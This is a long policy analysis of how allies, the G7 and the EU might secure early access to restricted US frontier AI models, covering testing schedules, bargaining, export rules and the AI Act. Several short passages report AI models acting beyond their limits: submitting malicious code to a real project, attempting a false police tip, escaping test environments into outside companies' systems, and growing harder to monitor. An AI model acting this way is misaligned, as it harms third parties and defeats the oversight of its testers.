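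They could also point to AISI's accident in July, when models took unauthorised actions during its tests. AISI (2026) explained in October that, in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI found no real-world harm and has since strengthened its test environment and monitoring. But Anthropic has had accidents too. In one of its tests, Claude tried to submit a false tip to the police about an unsolved murder. Both have had accidents, so careful conditions for testers make more sense than a rule based on nationality.

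A British laboratory is also not necessarily the most likely source of a leak. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. AISI can do most tests remotely, without holding the weights. Officials who were mainly worried about how many people saw a model early would also have to explain why METR could have early access.

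The British argument rests partly on independence. Simula found that some headline results in Anthropic's June system card depended on internal test systems or settings that outsiders could not get through the public API, so someone with early access has to check them. METR does some of this, but it studied AI research ability, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before publication. AISI published its own account of the July accident, separate from Anthropic's analysis. The US government can also provide independent findings, but a second team with different tests may catch what the first one misses.

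Britain also needs time to prepare. If AISI learns three weeks before release that a model can break into a common type of hospital network, British officials can warn hospitals and press suppliers for patches. They can do much less if they find out on the day anyone can buy the model.

These interests conflict less than the September request implied. Washington has good reason to want early notice of flaws in American systems, but getting it doesn't require AISI to wait a month before testing whether a model's safeguards hold.

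### A calendar for one release

The cost of waiting depends on whether the developer holds the launch for AISI. The calendar below starts with the executive order's maximum of 30 days for US review and makes these further assumptions:

1. The developer has a finished version on 1 March, and both governments test that version.
2. AISI needs 14 days, about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.
3. Each government finds one serious flaw that the other misses, and reports it on the last day of its tests.
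4. The developer takes 10 days to fix and recheck a flaw, and can work on two at once.
5. It releases the model to trusted partners and the public on the same day, after fixing every flaw it knows about.

| | US first, developer waits for AISI | US first, developer doesn't wait | Both test at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tests | 1 to 31 March | 1 to 31 March | 1 to 31 March |
| AISI tests | 31 March to 14 April | 31 March to 14 April | 1 to 15 March |
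| Developer fixes AISI's flaw | By 24 April | By 24 April | By 25 March |
| Release | 24 April | 10 April | 10 April |
| Time that users are exposed to AISI's flaw | None | 14 days | None |
| Time for Britain to prepare after AISI reports | 10 days | None | 26 days |

Testing in sequence delays the release by 14 days if the developer waits for both tests to finish. In general, testing in parallel saves the shorter of the two test periods. A developer with competitors would be reluctant to wait, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6.

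The middle column therefore shows the more likely result of a US-first rule. AISI finishes four days after the launch, and the flaw it finds stays unfixed for another ten days. Users would be exposed for the same 14 days even if US officials took only 15 days, because the developer would release the model 15 days earlier and AISI would still finish four days after the launch.

The case for parallel testing is weaker if the flaw AISI finds is minor, or if US testers would have found it anyway. If the developer changed the model substantially in response to US findings, AISI would also have to repeat some of its tests, but it could do so during the 10 days the developer spends fixing and rechecking the model.

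A compromise could protect the American head start without delaying AISI. Both governments would begin testing on 1 March. AISI would immediately report any flaw in the model to the developer and CAISI, but would not tell other British agencies about vulnerable software until 31 March, unless someone was already exploiting it. American agencies would have 30 days to secure their systems, and British agencies would have 10 days before the release on 10 April. Britain would have to accept that AISI might know about a vulnerability in a British hospital's software for a month without warning the hospital.

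Testing in sequence becomes impractical as the network grows. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like AISI in 10 other countries, including France and Japan. Ten bodies testing in turn for 14 days each would take 140 days, and the developer might have a newer model ready by then. The bodies could divide the tests more easily than most agencies, because several national institutes and some American evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

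### Access that rests on a request

No export rule barred Anthropic or OpenAI from giving AISI a model in September, so they could lawfully have refused the request, though they would have risked another letter from the Commerce Department.

An informal request leaves an ally with less recourse than the June directive, over which Legion LegalTech could at least sue. Like the foreign Glasswing partners in July, AISI had no decision to challenge and no date when the hold would end. The administration could restore access just as easily, and apparently did so after a British minister lobbied for it. A smaller ally might have had to wait longer.

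An agreement between the two governments could make it harder for US officials to delay British testing without Britain knowing. The United States would promise to let AISI start testing on the same day as CAISI. US officials who wanted a delay would send the developer and the British government a written request naming the model and giving the security reason. The delay would end after seven days unless a senior official renewed it with new reasons. The developer would also tell AISI about any informal request to withhold a model, so that officials could not avoid the procedure by phoning the company.

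Such an agreement would probably not be enforceable in court, and a future administration could withdraw from it. But if one had been in place in September, Britain would have known about the hold on Mythos 5.1 before the launch and could have asked for the reasons while AISI's findings could still affect the release.

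## Reaching agreement among the G7 governments

The allies had a chance to bargain together in June 2026, when G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France from the 15th to the 17th. The summit opened three days after the June directive, and users in all seven countries had lost Fable 5 on the same evening. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme but signed nothing, and no G7 government had announced one by early December. Britain apparently regained its early access to models in October by lobbying Washington on its own.

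### The talks at Évian

Delegates raised the idea with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The idea was to exempt a limited number of partners from the ban on foreign users. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), a Reuters report, based its account on three unnamed diplomats. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, and another expected no public statement. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

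No American official publicly accepted the idea of trusted partners. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* therefore overstates how far the talks got when it describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

On Wednesday 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen AI executives. President Trump brought Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron led talks with leaders and executives on releasing models through trusted partners. But Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said the lunch did not address the suspension "head-on". Both accounts can be right, since Macron also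 met several executives separately.

At the lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Amodei's version had three parts, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*:

1. Structured access to frontier models.
2. A framework for trade in chips and critical components that excludes China.
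3. Joint responses to AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence.

The first part comes closest to a partner network, but no published account explains who would qualify or what they could use. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced no binding commitments. Amodei also had a commercial reason to want an agreement on access, because his company could not sell its best model to anyone that week.

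Sam Altman of OpenAI asked instead for an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of models. His colleague Chris Lehane told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that creating standards could help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). On that view, allies would keep their access by adopting standards drawn up under American leadership. Mensch warned that American companies could make themselves unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". His company, Mistral, competes with them, but his point applies equally to an ally with no developer of its own.

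### What the leaders signed

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, according to Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*. They covered subjects such as critical minerals, cancer, migrant smuggling and children's safety online, and none was devoted to frontier AI. The leaders dealt with it in one paragraph of G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), where they gave three groups of officials something to do:

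- Finance ministers and central bank governors are to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from artificial intelligence".
- The G7 cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from financial authorities, is to "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices".
- Cybersecurity agencies receive encouragement to hold "further dialogue" with existing G7 groups.

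The paragraph commits officials to talks with no deadline and does not require anyone to provide a model. An ally trying to use the statement against another directive might instead cite the sentence in which the leaders "call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". Trump agreed to that wording when Lutnick's order had been in force for five days. But that sentence comes from a passage about energy and other commodities, and American officials would deny that a security control was arbitrary. They could also point to the leaders' promise to address "the risk of technology leakage".

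Bitter (2026), in the G7 Research Group's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, says the leaders went further, quoting a unanimous agreement on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. The quoted words are not in the growth statement and may come from the statement on children's safety. The agreement concerns how governments assess a model and would not entitle anyone to use it.

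Macron told reporters that the leaders had also agreed to build a platform on which "a number of democracies" would set common standards and share information on security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. His account is the only evidence of that agreement, since the growth statement doesn't mention a platform.

### What each government wanted

The American position was that caution protected allies too. Trump said only that "we have to be very careful" with AI and that the United States was leading China. On 25 June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the administration managed releases carefully so that "friends and partners around the world" did not suffer attacks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for delaying a public launch, but it doesn't explain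 why a Japanese power company should have to wait for a tool that finds flaws in its own systems when an American one does not.

Macron was the most openly critical. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but described the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if it might shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

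German Chancellor Friedrich Merz was milder. He hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" because the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", The National reported. He added that Europe had to catch up. The president of the European Commission also appealed to mutual interest.

Canada's focus shifted from getting access to US models towards testing them. In June, Carney had accepted American leadership of a coalition. By September he favoured a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities' rules but cannot impose them on members. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The new body would evaluate models before release. This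 would give Canada a say in whether a model was safe, but Canadian banks would still need permission to use a restricted one.

At a G7 ministers' meeting in October, Japan's minister for internal affairs, Hisayuki Fujii, said his government's priorities were cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, and the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan launched the process in 2023 as a set of international principles and a code of conduct. He had good reason to promote it, because Japan already runs the framework and would have an advantage if the G7 built on it. In the latest reporting round, 31 organisations voluntarily described how they follow the code, up from 19 in the first. Those reports can show an ally how a developer manages risk, but they don't affect whom the developer may serve.

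There is little on the public record from Italy or the United Kingdom about the scheme, and the main press accounts of the summit quote no minister from either country on access. The UK government's (2026) account of an earlier G7 digital meeting, published on 29 May, two weeks before the cut-off, stressed the security of AI systems. Afterwards, the UK's known demand was for AISI to test models early. The closest thing to a reaction from Italy came from Uljan Sharka, head of the Italian AI company Domyn, who was not speaking for his government. He said he did not blame Trump for acting against Anthropic.

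### After Macron's forecast

On 17 June Macron predicted progress within weeks on broadening access to the leading American models. Thirteen days later Lutnick lifted the controls, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide. But Macron had spoken specifically about Mythos, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. The summit may have added to the pressure on Lutnick, but the reasons he published were a new risk assessment and a set of promises from Anthropic, and no ally was a party to either.

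The main published result of the ministers' work came on 20 October, a month later than Macron had planned. Digital ministers from all seven countries and the EU met online, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, the statement covers the risks of misuse and of losing control of a model, and the precautions developers can take before and after release. It also calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. By this account, it contains nothing about trusted partners or access.

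The statement raises one option that could still help a partner network: a high-level group to coordinate the G7's existing channels during a serious, fast-moving incident involving a frontier model. Ministers considered the group but did not commit to creating it. Four bodies now share that work: one for digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for financial authorities and one under the foreign ministries. A sudden cut-off would concern all of them. With the group in place, Commerce would know whom to call in each capital before it suspended a model.

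France's presidency ends on 31 December, and under the usual rotation the United States takes over for 2027. American officials will then decide how much time the G7 spends on access to American models.

### Why allies may settle separately

Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" after the cut-off. But they made no joint public demand. A G7 statement could not have included one, because the United States has to agree to the text. *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, suggests that France could have published extra declarations for the other six and the guest countries to sign without Washington. France preferred not to risk alienating Trump.

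Each ally also has a reason of its own to avoid a joint demand. Suppose that Canada and Japan both want guaranteed access to restricted models. Each can hold out for a joint agreement or sign a separate deal with Washington. The numbers below are invented, and they follow from five assumptions:

1. Guaranteed access is worth 10 to each country.
2. Holding out costs a country 2, because its companies go without the models in the meantime.
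3. If both hold out, Washington settles for concessions that cost each of them 2.
4. If only one signs, Washington rewards it for breaking ranks by asking for concessions worth just 2. The other has lost its bargaining power and later has to concede 7.
5. If both sign separately, neither has waited, but each concedes 6.

| | Japan holds out | Japan signs separately |
|---|---|---|
| Canada holds out | Canada 6, Japan 6 | Canada 1, Japan 8 |
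| Canada signs separately | Canada 8, Japan 1 | Canada 4, Japan 4 |

If Japan waits, Canada gets a payoff of 8 by signing and 6 by waiting. If Japan signs, Canada gets 4 by signing and 1 by waiting. Canada therefore does better by signing whatever Japan does, and the same is true for Japan. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sign and get 4, although each would get 6 if both waited.

The result depends on the reward for signing first. Canada and Japan could promise each other to accept only terms that Washington also offers to the other. Washington would then gain nothing by offering one of them better terms, so a country that signed early would concede 6 and be left with 4. Canada would do better to wait, as long as it trusted Japan to keep the promise.

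A joint agreement may also be worth more than a separate one, because Washington would offend several governments at once by breaking it. If that extra security raised the value of joint access from 10 to 13, each country would get 9 by holding out together, more than the 8 it could get by defecting.

Real allies are less evenly matched than those in the table. France can wait longer than most because Mistral gives it a partial substitute for American AI models, and Mistral may even win customers while those models are unavailable. An ally that depends entirely on American developers will want to settle sooner. American officials might prefer one agreement to six, since they would have to negotiate and monitor each deal separately. The model shows why allied solidarity is fragile, but it doesn't prove that Washington would try to divide the allies.

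### The least secure member

One difficulty with a joint agreement is that each member depends on the others' security. Suppose six governments each hold a copy of a model's weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of having it stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6 per cent. If a seventh government with a 10 per cent chance joins, the group's risk rises to 1 − (0.99^6 × 0.90), or about 15 per cent. The other six can do little to reduce this added risk by improving their own defences.

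That member also has a weak incentive to improve its facility, because it would pay the whole cost while the harm from a stolen model would fall on all seven countries.

Remote access greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The developer can suspend one country's accounts without affecting the others. But if a team in one country finds a flaw in software that hospitals everywhere use, and someone steals the team's report before the supplier issues a patch, hospitals in the other six countries are exposed too.

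G7 governments would find it awkward to tell another member that its security wasn't good enough. Inspectors could avoid that by approving individual buildings and teams against a common standard instead of ranking countries. A government whose site failed could keep remote access while it fixed the problems.

### Aligning export rules

The US can hardly enforce its export rules on model weights held in an allied country unless that country also controls their export. In Canada, for example, the EAR still cover American weights, so Commerce can require a licence before anyone sends them on to another country. But American investigators can't search an office in Ottawa without Canadian help, and Canadian prosecutors can't bring charges unless the export is also an offence under Canadian law.

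Matching rules would close the gap, but adopting them would take time, as it did when Australia changed its law to qualify for the AUKUS exemption. The six allies would take different lengths of time to change their laws, especially as France, Germany and Italy share an EU regulation on dual-use exports. If the scheme started for every country at once, it could not begin until the last one had changed its law. If each country joined when it was ready, the first to join would again have little reason to wait for the rest.

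In addition to controls on weights, Amodei wanted coordinated limits on chip exports to China, according to Quartz (2026). Japan has large manufacturers of chip-making equipment with Chinese customers, so it would probably have to give up more than Italy in exchange for access.

### Access as a bargaining chip

American officials could ask for concessions unrelated to AI models. They might offer a country a place on the partner list if it dropped a tax on American technology companies, then threaten to take the country off the list during a later dispute. Chatham House notes that the Supreme Court has limited Trump's ability to raise tariffs at will. That may make access to models a more attractive form of pressure, although there is no public evidence that the administration has offered such a deal to a G7 ally.

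Macron's argument about American self-interest is the best reason to think Washington would use this power sparingly. A government that withdraws a model over a tax dispute shows all foreign customers that they could lose access too, and some will move to Mistral or an open-weight model. The threat does less harm to US interests while those alternatives remain clearly worse.

An agreement could limit the practice by allowing withdrawal only on listed security grounds. Officials could still invent a security reason, but it would be harder to defend if they had to produce evidence and accept a review, as the sample withdrawal clause requires.

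### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition on AI supply chains, is the closest example of a US-led partnership on AI. Helberg launched it in December 2025. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members recognise that a reliable supply chain is "indispensable to our mutual economic security". They also mention trustworthy AI systems, but the initiative concentrates on the minerals, chips, factories and energy that AI needs.

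Reports of Pax Silica's membership differ, partly because they count different things. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories at the launch. In June, The National named 20 countries and the EU as members, but a caption in the same article gave the total as 24 countries. The National also reported that 35 countries had signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists ten signatories to the San Francisco declaration of 15 November: three G7 members (the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan) and Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

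| G7 country | Named as a Pax Silica member in June 2026 | Signed the San Francisco declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| France | Only through the EU | No |
| Italy | Only through the EU | No |
| Canada | No | No |

The ten governments signed the declaration at what Helberg called a founders' retreat, which may explain why Germany, a later member, was not among them. They agreed to work together to protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI, and proposed five working groups on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The declaration does not specify how they will carry out this work. Bureaucracy Times describes no clause giving signatories access to a model or protecting them from an export order.

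The phrase "trusted partners" has a different meaning in Pax Pass, which Helberg announced in June. The scheme would give these partners faster customs processing when they move AI-related goods through Panama. A Japanese company could qualify to ship chips under it and still be unable to use Mythos 5.

Membership in Helberg's coalition has already failed twice to protect allies' access to US models. When Helberg presented the AI opportunity declaration on 25 June, he said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". That day the US government still barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5, including citizens of every member country. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AISI, although Britain was a member.

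In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg complained that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Allies made a similar complaint about American models in June. Japan and Britain nevertheless signed the San Francisco declaration five months later, with no published promise about models in return. The working group on adopting advanced AI could discuss access to models, but Canada, France, Germany and Italy would have to join the declaration first or negotiate elsewhere.

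## Fitting the arrangement to EU law and institutions

France, Germany and Italy cannot negotiate every part of a partner network on their own, because they have given some of the necessary powers to the European Union. The United States would have to deal with the European Commission, the EU's executive, on trade and AI regulation, and with 27 national governments on security and export licences. Japan can cover all of these subjects in one set of talks.

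### Who can sign

The EU treaties give the Union exclusive power over trade with other countries, including trade in services. Remote use of a model is a service, so France could not sign its own trade agreement guaranteeing French banks the right to buy access. The Commission negotiates trade agreements on instructions from the Council, where national ministers sit, and the Council and the European Parliament must both approve them.

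National security, however, "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" under the Treaty on European Union. France's cybersecurity agency could therefore arrange with its American counterpart to use Mythos on government networks without seeking EU approval.

A scheme that covers banks and agencies involves both trade and security. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar overlap in 1995, after Germany stopped a company from exporting an industrial oven to Libya. It held that controls on dual-use exports belong to EU trade policy even when their purpose is security, though Germany could still refuse a licence on public security grounds. If France and Germany signed a broad deal with Washington, the Commission could use similar reasoning to challenge the deal in court.

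Even a non-binding memorandum with the United States on access to frontier models would probably need the Council's approval. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding understanding with Switzerland because the Commission had not first obtained that approval.

The EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) sets a common list of controlled items, while national authorities decide on licences. Exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU. The regulation mostly concerns what leaves the EU, so a German bank needs no European licence to receive a model's answers from Virginia. A German agency that sent model weights to Canada would need one if the weights were on the list, but the Commission's 2025 update added no entry for them.

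The US might ask the EU for controls like those Australia adopted for AUKUS. The Commission's power to update the EU's export-control list on its own is mostly limited to changes agreed by international export-control groups. For other changes, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the regulation, or each government could add a national control, as the Netherlands did for chip-making machines in 2023. If the 27 governments decided separately, their controls would probably leave gaps.

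Most listed items can move between EU countries without a licence, but copying weights from Frankfurt to Warsaw is a reexport under the EAR and may need US permission. A German agency could obey both sets of rules by keeping the weights in Frankfurt, since EU law does not require it to move them. If an employee sent them to Warsaw, though, German prosecutors would probably have no export offence to charge.

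| What Washington might want | Who can agree to it |
|---|---|
| A trade agreement on AI services | The Commission negotiates, and the Council and Parliament approve |
| A non-binding memorandum with the EU | The Commission, with the Council's approval |
| Secure sites and vetted staff at national agencies | Each member state |
| EU-wide export controls on weights | Parliament and the Council, unless an international control group has agreed them first |
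| An exemption from the AI Act | Parliament and the Council, by changing the law |

### The EU's search for access

With no agreement between governments, EU bodies have asked the companies for models. In June Anthropic promised Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). On 10 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", as quoted in The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

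By then the model was three months old and Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1. Nieuws.nl reported that the new version had come out nine days earlier and was still closed to the EU. Regnier's announcement did not give ENISA a right to later versions.

OpenAI gave the EU access sooner. The EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in July, while it was still waiting for Mythos, and by September ENISA also had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The White House was involved in both companies' releases that summer, so the difference suggests that ENISA's wait also depended on the developer. In either case the access belongs to one agency, so a Spanish hospital can receive ENISA's warnings about flaws the agency finds but can't use the model itself.

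Talks with Washington have produced less. Axios reported that an EU delegation was in the United States in early July to settle the scope of a technology dialogue, how often it would meet and at what level. The two sides expected to discuss frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. By early December, neither appeared to have announced a first meeting.

The EU was also slow to back the San Francisco declaration, the November text from the US-led Pax Silica coalition. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected before the signing to vague definitions and risks to their regulatory autonomy. A day after ten governments signed, the Financial Times reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to follow that week. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026)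 relayed that report and noted that the declaration creates no common control list. Signing it would therefore leave the Dual-Use Regulation unchanged.

### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, also applies to foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has enforced its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents among these risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule.

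The AI Office can take several steps, and it doesn't have to use all of them:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a large-scale risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. It orders the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It fines the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

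For any company with sales above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of sales, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Models released before 2 August 2025 are exempt from supervision until August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025), but Fable 5 and its successors are too recent to qualify.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand API access to the model, its source code, its weights, or access to the servers that run it. Its evaluators can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, if necessary to protect the evaluation.

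In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act and there is a risk of serious harm. A European hospital could therefore lose a model because of a decision by either the Commission or the US government, and the sample withdrawal clause would protect it only against a US decision.

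The Commission can't use these powers to get ENISA a tool for finding flaws in hospital software, because an evaluation has to check compliance or investigate large-scale risks. But it may be able to examine the restricted Mythos 5.1, which Europeans can't buy, because Fable 5.1, which went on public sale, has the same weights. If the AI Office evaluated Fable 5.1 with the access that Anthropic's employees have, it could see what the model does without its safeguards. Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5.1 is a separate product that it never placed on the EU market.

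The AI Office would have few people to do this work. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that about 40 of its staff worked on AI safety.

### When Washington forbids a disclosure that Brussels demands

Suppose that on 1 March the AI Office orders Anthropic to provide a model's weights and source code within 15 days. On 5 March Commerce sends Anthropic a letter like the June directive, requiring a licence for every export of that model.

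Sending the weights or source code to Brussels is an export, so Anthropic has to apply for a licence. The licence is unlikely to arrive before the Commission's deadline on 16 March. Inviting the evaluators to San Francisco would not solve the problem, since showing source code to a Belgian there is a deemed export. Anthropic could offer remote use of the model, which is probably not an export, but the June letter also covered remote use.

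Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to give it access to a model, with no exemption for a company whose own government forbids that access. The EU treaties let a member state withhold information to protect its essential security interests, but neither the United States nor an American company has that right. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would probably impose a lower one on a developer that had applied for an export licence and offered everything else.

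If Anthropic obeyed Commerce, as it did in June, the Commission might decide that it can't establish whether the model is safe, and restrict the model's sale. European customers would then lose access even if Commerce had exempted them all from its letter.

An informal request, like the one the White House made in September about AISI, would put the developer in a weaker legal position. If the developer refused the AI Office because of the request, it could not even claim that it had no choice.

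US and EU requirements can also conflict even without a ban. An access agreement with Washington might require the developer to log every foreign user's requests, while the Commission can require it to turn off logging for an evaluation. An independent auditor could hold those logs and open them only if both governments agreed that someone had misused the model.

Commerce could prevent most of these conflicts by authorising AI Act evaluations in any rule or letter. In return, the Commission could agree that evaluators will work on the developer's servers and ask for weights only when other forms of access are insufficient. The Commission must already keep the access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", according to the English text on EUR-Lex. It must also consider an expert's information security before appointing them, which could partly reassure American officials about leaks.

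### The planned investigations

The AI Office's first major cases may concern the two companies that EU bodies have been asking for access. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

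In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

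Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The models escaped during tests, so on this view the AI Office has no case. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the open question.

The Commission has some counterarguments. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess those risks. The exclusion also ends once a model is on the market, so it gives little protection to a developer testing a model that Europeans can already buy.

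A weaker argument is that these tests count as testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does not exempt, because the models affected real organisations. But the developers had meant to keep the tests isolated, and the Act defines real-world testing in terms of deliberate trials outside the laboratory. The Commission therefore has a good case if the model was already on sale in Europe, but a doubtful one if the developer had never released it.

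The answer matters for a partner network because US agencies test new models before release. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has little authority during that period, and the agencies can finish their review before EU obligations begin. If the Commission is right, it could ask a developer how it contains a model that US officials are still testing, and some of the answers might be classified.

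### Whether the rules are open to negotiation

Regnier told Axios in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". This partly reflects the law, since the Commission cannot suspend an act of Parliament and the Council. But the Commission does choose which cases to open, how large a fine to seek and whether to accept another body's test results, and an American negotiator could reasonably ask about all three.

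The Trump administration has attacked the EU's digital rules when they affect American companies, and Brussels recently announced an €890 million fine on Google under its digital markets law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that Washington could also treat enforcement of the AI Act as "an attack on US commercial interests". The article also cites industry's complaint that compliance diverts money from engineers to lawyers. Some models may reach Europe a few weeks late as a result.

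US officials can add that the burden falls mainly on US companies, because most frontier developers are American, and that every extra office with access to model weights is another place the weights could leak from. EU officials can reply that the Act applies to France's Mistral on the same terms, and that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the voluntary code explaining how to comply. US agencies also ask developers for access to unreleased models.

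The American objection is reasonable when the Commission asks for a copy of the weights, but much less convincing when it asks for documents or remote testing, which is close to what CAISI does.

The Commission is also under pressure at home not to make concessions. In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, including through fines and removal from the market, Uuk reports. The EU has also renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that the Democrats' midterm victories will make one easier to reach. If the Commission dropped an investigation in return for a place on the partner list, it would undermine the EU's case for common rules. It could more easily defend an agreement to share test results.

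### France and Germany in, Poland out

Suppose the US admits France and Germany to the scheme but leaves out Poland, as BIS did in the Diffusion Rule. A company headquartered in Lyon makes control software for power grids and wants to use Mythos to search its code for flaws. It has 30 engineers in Lyon, four of whom are Polish citizens, and another 20 in Leipzig and 10 in Kraków. Which of them can use the model depends on how the scheme defines a French or German user.

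| Engineer | By the employer's headquarters | By place of work | By nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| French citizen in Lyon | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Polish citizen in Lyon | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| German citizen who moves from Leipzig to Kraków | Admitted | Loses access | Admitted |
| Polish citizen in Kraków | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded |

If the American terms included a nationality test, the company could comply with EU law only by breaking those terms or by doing without Mythos for everyone. EU law forbids employers to treat workers from other member states worse than local nationals in pay and working conditions, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2000 that this binds private companies. Denying four engineers in Lyon a tool their colleagues use, because they are Polish, would probably be unlawful. EU law allows exceptions for public security, but a government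 normally has to show that the particular person is a threat. An American condition that applied to all Poles would not meet that standard.

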